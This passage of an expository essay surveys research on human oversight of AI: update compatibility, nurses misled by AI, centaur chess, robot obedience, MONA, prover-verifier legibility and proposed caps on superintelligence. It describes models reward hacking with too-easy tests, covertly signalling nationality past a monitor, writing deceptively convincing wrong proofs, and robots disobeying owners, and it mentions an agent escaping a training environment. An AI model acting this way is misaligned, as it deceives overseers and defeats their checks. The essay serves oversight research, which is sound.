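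To test this, Bansal and colleagues had online workers play a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether boxes were defective. Workers could not tell whether a box was defective themselves, but they could learn when Marvin made mistakes, for example on blue squares. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Workers could also choose to have the correct answer worked out for them, which earned nothing.

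The AI, Marvin, was right 80% of the time for the first 75 boxes. An update then raised its accuracy to 85% for some workers. When the new version made mistakes only on boxes the old version also got wrong, workers earned more. When it made mistakes on boxes the old version had judged correctly, they earned less than workers whose Marvin had not improved.

This can happen because of how the worker is paid. A worker who knows exactly when the old Marvin fails accepts 80 of every 100 answers, all correct, and earns $3.20. Suppose the new Marvin makes all 15 of its mistakes on boxes the worker has learned to trust it with. If the worker accepts the same 80 answers, the 65 right ones earn $2.60 and the 15 wrong ones lose $2.40, which leaves $0.20.

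This loss occurred because the update changed which mistakes Marvin made and the workers could not see the change, not because Marvin became more skilled. An update that changed its mistakes without making it more accurate would have done at least as much harm. The damage was partly temporary, since the workers gradually learned the new pattern, but a doctor might need months to do the same, and several patients might be harmed in that time.

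Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. Ordinary training can do badly by this measure. In one test, they trained a model to predict deaths in hospital using 200 examples, then trained another using 5,000. The second was better overall, but its compatibility was only 40%. Developers can improve compatibility by adding a penalty for new mistakes:

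total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old model got right

A larger λ makes the developer's model correct on more of the cases the old model got right. In the tests, a moderate improvement in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, but a large one could reduce it a lot.

### Training an AI for the team's result

Developers can also train an AI to maximize the team's accuracy instead of its own. In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) report that one such system improved team accuracy by up to 9% (six percentage points, from 69.1% to 75.1%).

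The task was to identify pictures of everyday objects and dog breeds. Amin and colleagues assume that people ignore the AI when they feel confident, as they usually do with the objects. When people are unsure, they may follow the AI, but they are less likely to if it often disagrees with them when they are confident. The researchers therefore trained one model to imitate people's judgements when they are confident, to win their trust, and another to be accurate when they are unsure. For each picture, the system shows the more confident model's answer.

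| System | AI alone | AI with a simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| One model trained for team accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two specialist models | 82.6% | 75.1% |

Working alone, the simulated person was right 65.1% of the time. The second row is the best evidence that a less accurate AI can be a better partner, although the gain over the standard AI is less than two points. The two specialists together were much more accurate than the standard AI, so their result does not show that the team gained from a weaker AI. The person lowered the specialists' combined accuracy by 7.5 points.

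Amin and colleagues simulated people's decisions using answers and confidence ratings from an earlier study of 500 images, so no real people used any of these systems. They also stopped training each model at about human accuracy to leave room for a human contribution, so the results are weak evidence about superhuman AI. An AI that agrees with people to win their trust is also a problem for oversight, because it will endorse some of their confident mistakes. Its agreement is therefore no evidence that they are right.

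### Nurses and misleading predictions

Overriding an AI too rarely can do as much harm as overriding it too often. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods tested this with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) identifies their paper as *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025.

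Each participant reviewed 10 real intensive care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. They always saw the patient's vital signs and test results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's estimate of the risk of an emergency, its notes on relevant data, both, or neither.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports a study in which participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, but 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading.

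The score can fall by more than 100% because it measures how well participants separated emergencies from other cases. Suppose that without AI they rate emergencies three points higher than other cases on average. If that difference falls by 120% with AI, they rate emergencies 0.6 points lower than other cases, so they are more worried about the patients who are not emergencies.

The AI was not generally better than the nurses. It had trouble with some cases that they handled easily alone, and its worst predictions led them to misjudge those cases. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the AI's notes made little difference even when they did not support its prediction. Rayo said that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overrode everything else. The researchers do not think the participants were lazy or had consciously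 left the decision to the AI.

These figures describe the extremes and do not show whether such a tool would help in a hospital. Suppose every prediction were either as good as the best or as bad as the worst, with effects at the middle of each range. The tool would then improve the average score unless more than about 36% of its predictions were bad. But the average can improve even if a few patients die because a nurse who would have noticed the danger believed the AI. Morey and colleagues therefore want developers to test people and AI together, and to report results separately for when the AI does well, does poorly and fails.

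### What a weaker partner can add

Chess is the best-known case of people improving on superhuman programs. In freestyle chess, players may use computers however they like, and people call a team of human and computer a centaur. The University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* lists eight events in the main tournament series, held from 2005 to 2008.

Two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first freestyle chess tournament with the help of three computers. They were rated only 1685 and 1398, but they beat teams that included strong grandmasters, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Two powerful machines from the Hydra project, which many people had expected to win, did not reach the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*.

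These results show that strong players do not always make the best partners for a computer, but not how much the amateurs' own chess judgement contributed. Cramton and Stephen may have won because they were good at comparing several programs and deciding which positions to examine for longer. No one tested how their computers would have done without them.

The human advantage may already have been shrinking by 2007. In *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007), Nickel reported that a 32-processor machine playing on its own won the main stage of the sixth event and qualified for the final.

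In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) simulated a team to find out how a weaker partner might help. The team paired Maia, the program that imitates human players, with Leela, which learned by playing against itself. Both chose moves without looking ahead. When their moves differed, a manager decided which one to play. In the first test, Maia and Leela were about equally strong, and the team played against a version of Stockfish.

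| Player or manager | Share of points |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35.2% |
| Maia alone | 40.0% |
| Team with an expert chess engine as manager (best result) | 50.1% |
| Team with a trained manager | 54.4% |
| Team with an "oracle" as manager | 79.9% |

The expert was a stronger version of Stockfish that would have scored 94.2% at its deepest setting if it had played the games itself. It was much less successful as a manager, probably because it evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game. The strong player that ignores a coming handover makes the same mistake. The trained manager learned from the results of earlier games which partner to rely on in which kinds of position. It had no access to the moves they suggested.

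The oracle used the opponent's actual program to simulate how the game would continue after each suggested move. No real manager could do this, but the oracle's results show how much better the team might have done with the same suggestions.

Shoresh and Loewenstein then replaced Leela with three successively stronger versions and strengthened the opponent to match. Both the expert and the trained manager still improved on Leela alone with the first version, but neither did with the two strongest. The oracle still produced large gains with sparing use of the weaker partner's moves. By the formula, a much weaker partner can still help if *r* is small and the person takes over only where *h* is well above *a*, but the expert and the trained manager could not tell where that was.

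Even the oracle's result may overstate the value of human-like judgement. Because the oracle had advance access to the opponent's exact replies, it could exploit a bad move that happened to set a trap. Shoresh and Loewenstein did not test whether arbitrary moves would have helped the oracle as much as Maia's did. They also did not test real people, who could discuss a position or investigate it further before choosing.

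### When an AI should disobey

An AI that receives orders must also decide whether to follow the person. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot built to pursue its owner's aim, which it has to infer from the owner's orders. The owner knows the aim but sometimes gives the wrong order.

Suppose a passenger tells an automated car each morning to take either the motorway or the coast road, and presses the wrong button 10% of the time. The passenger chooses the motorway five times and then the coast road. If the car assumes that the passenger always prefers the same route, and at first considered both equally likely, the odds that the passenger prefers the motorway are

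(0.9⁵ × 0.1) : (0.1⁵ × 0.9) = 6,561 : 1

The car will conclude that the last order was a slip and take the motorway. If its assumptions are correct, it will serve the passenger better than a car that always obeys.

Milli and colleagues define a robot's autonomy advantage as the average extra value it achieves by using its own judgement instead of following orders. They prove that this advantage is never negative for a robot that makes the best possible use of the evidence. If its owner ever makes mistakes, such a robot will sometimes disobey. The more mistakes the owner makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what the owner wants.

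The proof assumes that the robot's model of its owner is correct. Suppose the passenger chose the coast road to drop a child at a school there, but the car's model includes only speed and scenery. The car would calculate with the same confidence that the order was a mistake, and it would be wrong. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models left out things their owners cared about disobeyed too often, and some would have done better to obey every order. Adding irrelevant considerations to the model was much safer, because it made the robots more obedient and they still did better than robots that always obeyed.

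Milli and colleagues suggest a safeguard in which the robot obeys for a trial period and records how often its model would have led it to follow an owner's first order. A suitable model should nearly always lead the robot to follow that order. If it does not, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, this helped robots with incomplete models and did not hurt those with complete ones.

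The simulations treat human mistakes as random, but people also make the same mistake repeatedly, which a robot could misread as a preference. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now they should err on the side of obedience. Even highly skilled robots need this caution, because a car that drives better than any human can still be wrong about where its passenger needs to go.

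### What a veto is worth

Even when a team does worse than its AI alone, there may be good reason to let the human keep the power to intervene. The experiments measure how often people and AI get ordinary cases right, but a veto may be most valuable in a rare case that no experiment includes.

Suppose an overseer's interventions lower accuracy from 90% to 86%, as in the first example, adding 40 mistakes per 1,000 decisions. Suppose also that those 1,000 decisions have a 1% chance of including a disaster as bad as 10,000 ordinary mistakes. If the overseer would stop half of such disasters, the veto prevents harm equal to 0.01 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 50 ordinary mistakes on average. That is more than the 40 it adds, so the veto is worth keeping. If the overseer would stop only 13.6% of them, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, the benefit falls to 13.6 mistakes and the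 veto does more harm than good.

The researchers also score decisions against a right answer they already know. The experiments therefore cannot show how useful an overseer would be if the AI were skilfully pursuing the wrong aim, as the car was when it ignored the trip to school.

Most of the people in these experiments replaced the AI's answer with their own. An overseer who can only stop an action, or send it to someone else for a second opinion, may do much less damage, but this depends on the task. Wrongly blocking a coding agent from deleting some files usually causes a delay of a few minutes, since the agent can delete them later, whereas wrongly stopping an automated car on a motorway could kill someone.

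## Should an AI be limited to what its overseer can follow?

An overseer who can stop an AI's actions still has to know which ones to stop. People are often bad at this, so researchers and AI companies have suggested three ways to adapt the AI to the overseer instead.

Suppose a coding agent could make a slow database ten times faster with a design that no programmer would understand, or five times faster with a familiar one. An agent that models its partner predicts what the programmer will do, understand or miss, and chooses accordingly. It picks the familiar design if the programmer will maintain the database, but is free to pick the faster one if nobody else will ever work on it. The Expector, a chess program, chose its moves this way, by predicting what its weak partner would play.

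Matching the partner is stricter, because it limits the AI's actions or ability to what people can follow. One version allows the agent only actions that its overseer can evaluate. The agent then has to use the familiar design, even if it will maintain the database itself, unless it can show the programmer that the strange design is sound. The other version caps the AI's overall ability relative to people. Under that cap, companies would not build an agent so far ahead of its overseers, so the strange design might never come up.

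Human-regularized search falls between modelling and matching, since it lets an AI make an unusual move only when the gain is large enough.

### Rewarding only what the overseer can foresee

The most developed method for keeping an AI to actions its overseer can evaluate comes from Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from the way reinforcement learning normally works. An AI learns to value an action by everything that follows from it:

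value of an action = reward now + expected later rewards

This is how AlphaGo learned to play moves like its 37th in the second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder. It is also how an AI can learn to cheat in several steps, when no single step looks wrong. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the second term:

value of an action = reward now + overseer's forecast of the action's usefulness

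The agent acts, and the overseer scores how much the action should help with the rest of the task, without looking at what it led to. Training then makes the action more or less likely based only on the immediate reward and that score. Later outcomes affect only the value of later actions. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer.

In the simplest of three experiments, an agent on a grid had to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earned 1 point per box and lost 0.01 per move. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so an agent that first blocked the camera's view with one box could score with both. If the honest route takes 6 moves, it earns 0.94 points, and if the cheat takes 15, it earns 1.85, so ordinary training favours the cheat.

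Under MONA, blocking the camera loses the agent 0.01 points immediately, and the extra point for the second box comes too late to count. To discourage the move, the overseer only has to see no use in it, even without recognising it as cheating.

### Easy tests and hidden nationalities

The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model. Both training methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step counted towards the first step.

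In the programming experiment, the model first wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward for writing valid and correct tests, and another if the program passed them. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to write correct tests that were too easy. For example, if all ten tests for a prime-number checker use primes, a program that always answers "yes" will pass. MONA gave the model no reason to make its tests easy. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on a thorough set of tests it had not seen.

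In the loan experiment, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time, while nationality predicted it every time.

The ordinary model learned to signal the applicant's nationality covertly through its tone. It described the same finances favourably when the applicant was Welsh and sceptically when the applicant was English. The ordinary model did much worse when the researchers changed the nationality on an application but not the right decision, which confirmed that it was using the nationality. The MONA model was unaffected by the change and scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

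The monitor may not be why the model hid the role of nationality. The researchers once reversed the monitor's reward by accident, so that the model earned more for mentioning nationality. The model still hid it, probably because it already tended to avoid the subject.

### What MONA gives up

In these experiments, the MONA models lost only the reward they would have gained by cheating. None of the experiments contained a good strategy that the overseer could not understand, so they do not measure the method's main disadvantage, which is that it can keep a model from learning such strategies. Farquhar and colleagues accept that AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA, because people did not see its value in advance. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought too weak to do serious undetected harm.

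The grid experiment measured how poor forecasts by the overseer affect the agent. When the researchers added random errors to the overseer's scores, an agent that considered only the next step became less reliable at the task. Its performance recovered when it could count real rewards a few steps ahead, but it began cheating again when it could look further ahead.

Basing approval on results can also bring the problem back. Another version of the loan experiment replaced the overseer's opinion with a simulation, in which a fixed copy of the model read the rewritten application and decided on the loan. The model in training learned to influence the copy through tone, just as it had influenced itself. For MONA to work, approval has to depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on how it turns out.

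The strictest question an overseer can ask about an action is whether it would help if the overseer had to finish the task. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be better to ask whether an action would help if the agent continued the task, because people can recognise good plans that they could not carry out.

In the earlier handover example, plan A was better if the AI finished it and plan B was better if a human did. Whatever the chance of a handover, an overseer who asked the strict question would approve of plan B, and one who asked the other question and understood both plans would approve of plan A. To choose well, the overseer also has to estimate that chance, so matching still requires some modelling.

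MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that recognizes the tests and returns memorized answers. Each step therefore has to be small enough for the overseer to evaluate. If a coding agent submits 50,000 lines in one step, the overseer cannot evaluate them.

The overseers in these experiments had an incomplete view, and the experiments did not require superhuman skill. Anyone who read the ten tests could have seen that they were too easy. The hidden nationality is an example of opacity because the model based its decisions on information it had concealed.

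### Training a strong model to convince a weak checker

An overseer can evaluate more of an AI's actions if the AI explains them well. But training can destroy legibility, which is how easily a given person can understand and check an action or argument.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on primary-school maths problems and rewarded it only for right answers. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unreadable. People had 45 seconds to check each solution, and they made nearly twice as many errors as they did with solutions from a less heavily trained model, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

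The researchers then tried training the model, the "prover", to convince a much weaker one, the "verifier". The verifier had used about a thousandth as much computing power in its initial training. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from the original prover and from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practised two roles. In the helpful role it tried to write right solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role it tried to write wrong ones that did.

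In the second stage, the researchers compared each solution with the prover's other attempts at the same problem. A solution that was less convincing than average always scored −1. A more convincing solution gained points equal to its margin above the average if it suited the role, and lost that many if it did not. In the helpful role, a wrong solution that was more convincing than average therefore lost more points the more convincing it was.

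In each new round, the verifier trained on the sneaky solutions from the round before, so the same trick rarely worked twice. Over time, the prover took longer to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. People also judged the helpful solutions more quickly and accurately, and by the end found them as easy to check as the original model's solutions.

The choice of verifier mattered. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable, while one as large as the prover left the prover accurate but hard for people to follow. The researchers could not rule out badly chosen settings as the cause, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check anything, and that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier like itself. Chess agents likewise helped Maia most when their designers prepared them for a player like Maia.

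The requirement that the prover be right also mattered. In another version, the researchers rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, much as developers reward language models for pleasing human judges. People did not get significantly better at checking the results, though this was a small pilot study with design flaws.

### The price of a readable solution

The legible prover was less accurate than the one trained only to be right. OpenAI says it improved half as much, and *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the two models' accuracy at about 60% and 80%, respectively. Researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

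Whether a more legible but less accurate model is the better choice depends on how much harm an undetected mistake does. Suppose people accept every right solution, but spot only 30% of the wrong ones from the more accurate model and 90% from the legible one. For every 100 problems, they accept 80 right and 14 wrong solutions from the first model, and 60 right and 4 wrong from the second. With the legible model, they get 20 fewer right solutions and accept 10 fewer wrong ones, so it is the better choice if an undetected mistake does more than twice as much harm as a right solution does good.

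The tax may also be avoidable. Kirchner and colleagues had their prover find the answer and explain it in the same text, but suggested giving the two jobs to separate models. Kim and Lee did so, training a "solver" only to be right and a "translator" to turn its solution into one that a weaker model could check. They penalized the translator for making the solver's wrong answers convincing.

| Small model on maths problems | Accuracy |
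|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only to be right | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to do both | 22.3% |

The translator kept nearly all of the solver's accuracy, but the comparison may exaggerate the benefit. The single model had no chance to work on a problem before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee note could explain much of its poor result. They did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

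The maths in both studies was easy. The participants in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment could have solved the problems given more than 45 seconds for each, so their errors came from opaque solutions and lack of time. Both methods also need problems with known answers, and nobody knows the right answer for a ten-year company plan.

### Reasoning that people can still read

Since 2024, much of the work on legibility has concerned a language model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Overseers can read this text for signs of trouble. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that this opportunity might be lost if companies greatly expand training that rewards only results, since such training gives a model no reason to keep its reasoning readable.

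Models' reasoning may already be drifting away from ordinary language, according to findings by Schoen and colleagues cited in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026). The paper recommends that developers publish scores from 0 to 4 for how well a person with the user's language skills could follow the reasoning unaided. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all report some evidence of legibility, but they define it differently.

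Readable reasoning can also be incomplete. A model could write four clear sentences and leave out the step that determined its answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore scores "coverage" separately from readability. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed to reach its answer.

Developers could train the reasoning itself to be easier to monitor, as *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) does. But the model may then learn to write reasoning that looks good and no longer reflects how it reaches its decisions. Kirchner and colleagues prefer a translator partly because it leaves the original reasoning unchanged. However, someone reading the translation sees only a tidy argument for the answer. That is enough to check a maths solution, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the solver found it, but not to learn why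 an agent chose to delete a file.

### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

Capping an AI's overall ability would spare the overseer some of these judgements. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes the essay's two principles. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

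Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that Altman and Brockman cite the danger of an AI having bad aims, but also argue that even if developers align AI perfectly, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

Wiener's and Bainbridge's arguments about overseers who cannot tell when to intervene support limiting an AI to what its overseer can follow. However, people can control work they could not do themselves if they can check it, as with a sudoku. The argument for the limit is strongest for work they cannot check, such as the ten-year company plan.

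The argument also depends on why control matters. If it matters only because it protects against bad decisions, people would have little need to control an AI with reliably good aims and judgement. Altman and Brockman want to preserve human control over the future, along with freedom and individual agency, so they would consider losing control harmful even if the AI governed well. Someone who cares only about results could reasonably disagree.

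Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not state where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not. The proposal does say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes considers it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair description of the current text, which would not stop any company from building anything, but a later agreement could add the missing numbers and penalties.

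### Why perplexity is a poor ceiling

OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Suppose a model gives probability *p* to the piece of text that actually comes next. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, and

perplexity = *e*^loss

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own unpublished code, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely pieces of text the model is choosing among, fell from 2.7 to 2.1.

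Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures, welcomed shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but identified three weaknesses in using it as the basis for a limit.

First, loss does not reflect what a model learns later from reinforcement learning. The table gives some figures from Kaplan's post, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The index is Anthropic's own measure of general capability, and higher is better.

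| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are similar, although the models are almost three years apart. A cap set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all the progress between them.

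The second weakness is that developers can change the number without changing what the model can do. For example, suppose one model predicts a word as a single piece with a loss of 1.2, and another predicts it as three pieces with a loss of 0.4 each. Both have predicted the word equally well, but the second has a third of the loss per piece. Each company also uses its own code for the test. Kaplan says people can compare the companies' trends, but not their scores.

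The third is that a cap on loss would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". The experiments on MONA and legibility suggest why, since rewarding results taught models to cheat over several steps and write solutions that people struggled to check.

A cap could still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity have improved 52% as fast as the best models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. At that rate, a year's progress would take almost two years. The delay would probably be shorter, because companies that could no longer lower their models' perplexity would put more effort into other kinds of training.

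Another drawback of perplexity for this purpose is that it measures nothing about people, so a model's score is the same whether its overseer is an expert or a beginner. It also cannot show whether a model is superhuman at a particular task. Leela, for example, is superhuman at chess but cannot predict text at all. Kaplan's post proposes combining several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The first at least concerns whether people can keep control.

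### What people would lose

Limiting an AI to plans its overseer can follow gives up some good even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose an AI has 100 plans that its overseer cannot follow. Ninety-nine of them would each do 1 unit more good than a familiar plan, and the other would do harm. Forbidding them all is worthwhile only if that harm exceeds 99 units. A bad plan could do that much harm when the AI is running a power grid, but not when it is playing chess.

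A restriction on actions can vary by task. An AI could be allowed to find strange solutions to sudokus or suggest unusual molecules for chemists to test, but be required to stick to plans that people understand when it controls a power grid. A cap on overall ability applies to every task, so it would also rule out an AI that finds a new medicine, but it protects against dangers that nobody has thought to restrict.

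Of the three proposals, modelling reduces the AI's strength the least, because the AI makes concessions only when it expects the person to need them. This makes modelling a good way to improve the results of a handover, but a poor safeguard, because the AI decides when the person's limits matter.

### Whose limits, and how good is their judgement?

Overseers differ in how much they can follow. Suppose a specialist can follow 90% of a medical AI's plans and a junior doctor can follow half of them. If the hospital restricts the AI to plans that both can follow, it loses at least half of the plans. If it lets the specialist set the limit, the junior doctor will sometimes approve plans without understanding them. The hospital could send the harder plans to the specialist, which works as long as the specialist has time. Farquhar and colleagues would also let a research team or a prediction market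 forecast a plan's value, although they warn that traders who spot a successful cheat might simply bet on it.

None of this helps when an overseer can understand an action but is not paying attention, like the testers who approved dangerous commands from Claude Code. An AI could allow for this by predicting when its overseer is tired and saving important requests for later. But the prediction might be wrong, as the Expector's were when it played with an unfamiliar partner.

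Asking the actual overseer avoids the need for such predictions, but people can be wrong about what they understand. In a study by Wen and colleagues, judges working in a hurry accepted more wrong answers after the models had trained on human approval. A rule that allows only plans the overseer claims to follow would have let those answers through.

The overseer's standard may also be bad. Suppose a doctor wrongly believes that antibiotics cure colds. Under MONA, a medical AI would earn approval for prescribing them, and its reward would never fall when patients recovered no faster. Ordinary reinforcement learning would correct this mistake if it rewarded recovery. Defenders of MONA can reply that the doctor should read the clinical trials before forecasting, and Farquhar and colleagues allow whole research projects as a basis for approval. Such research would make the forecasts better but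 slower and more expensive.

### Competitors who accept no limit

A company that restricts its AI may lose customers to one that does not. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that the pause hurt its competitive position. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

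This objection is weakest against modelling, because customers want an AI whose work they can take over, so a company can profit from building one. Legible answers may sell too, especially if a translator can provide them with almost no loss of accuracy. MONA and a cap on ability are harder for one company to sustain alone, since both can mean giving up results that a rival would achieve.

An agreement would help only if companies could check that the others were keeping to it. They cannot do this with perplexity scores that each company calculates on its own private code. Kaplan's post mentions evaluators working inside the companies, a measure that The Rupture Brief notes is missing from OpenAI's proposals. Even with reliable inspections, the agreement would not bind a developer that refused to sign.

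### Knowing what a person will miss

An AI that can predict its overseer's mistakes can help prevent them or take advantage of them. The Expector did both, steering its partner away from errors and setting traps for the opposing Maia. Kirchner and colleagues trained a single model to play both the helpful and sneaky provers, and only its instructions determined which role it took. As the model learned to write solutions that were easier to check, it also learned to write wrong ones with subtler flaws.

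Limiting an AI to actions its overseer approves still leaves some danger, because the AI gains by winning approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that under MONA an agent has no incentive to influence its later rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets now, for example by making a useless action sound promising. Rewarding the agent for actual outcomes instead would remove that incentive but restore the incentive to cheat over several steps.

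Developers can make exploitation harder by training whoever checks an AI's work on that AI's own deceptive examples, as the verifier was trained on the sneaky prover's solutions. A cap on ability would probably help less than it seems, because the models that misled Wen and colleagues' judges were small, and no limit on superintelligence would have applied to them.

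## Teaching the human, checking by machine, or removing the handover

Limiting an AI's ability sacrifices some of the good it could do. Three other remedies leave its ability intact. Teaching people what the AI knows could help anyone who has to continue its work, act alongside it or judge it. Machine checking helps people judge work that is too long or too opaque for them to follow. Removing the handover means nobody has to take over from the AI at short notice, so it no longer matters whether a driver, for example, was paying attention.

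### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

AlphaZero learned chess without studying human games, so it may use ideas that people don't know. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find such ideas and teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

When AlphaZero looks ahead, it compares the line of play it prefers with lines it rejects. Its network represents each position as a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers searched for another list, *v*, with few non-zero entries, such that at every step

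*v* · *z*(preferred line) ≥ *v* · *z*(rejected line)

The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. A list that meets this condition measures something AlphaZero tends to increase when it follows its plan. That might be how active its pieces are, which every good player knows about, or something that has no name.

Schut and colleagues tested which candidate ideas could be taught. For each idea, they took a version of AlphaZero from partway through its training that seldom chose the finished program's moves in positions illustrating the idea. They then checked whether studying examples improved its choices in positions it had not seen. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers dropped 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not account for them consistently better than human games did.

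In one of the resulting puzzles, AlphaZero moves its queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage. Most players would instead use a rook to press their attack on the enemy king.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve a set of puzzles, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Nobody told them what the ideas were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

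| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

Schut and colleagues call this only a proof of concept. They divided the puzzles between the two tests at random, but each test had only about four puzzles per idea, so a slightly easier set could explain much of one player's gain. The study also had no comparison group that practised on other hard puzzles. The grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves, although players at that level do so anyway.

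The champions were also the best students available, and the researchers had picked ideas for being teachable. A club player might learn nothing from the same puzzles, and the champions themselves might be unable to learn most of the other ideas AlphaZero uses. Even after seeing the solution to one puzzle, a grandmaster called it a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

Nobody tested whether the grandmasters became better partners for AlphaZero. Ciancarini and Pareschi point out that showing people have improved does not show that they and an AI perform better together.

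### Go professionals after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have had years to learn from superhuman programs. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million of their moves from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each one, the superhuman program KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after the move they made and after the move KataGo would have made. The score for a move is

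100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

A player who could have had a 55% chance of winning but chose a move that left 52% therefore scores 97.

Scores hardly changed between 1950 and 2016. They rose after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 and developers released other superhuman programs the following year. Shin and colleagues found that familiar moves scored about 0.6 points higher than before, after allowing for differences between players. That gain is small for one move, but such gains can add up over the 30 moves each player makes in the first 60.

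Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. The first new move in a game used to score about 0.6 points less than other moves, but afterwards it scored only about 0.1 less.

Memorizing the programs' openings cannot explain all of this improvement. About 60% of the players' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 about 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before.

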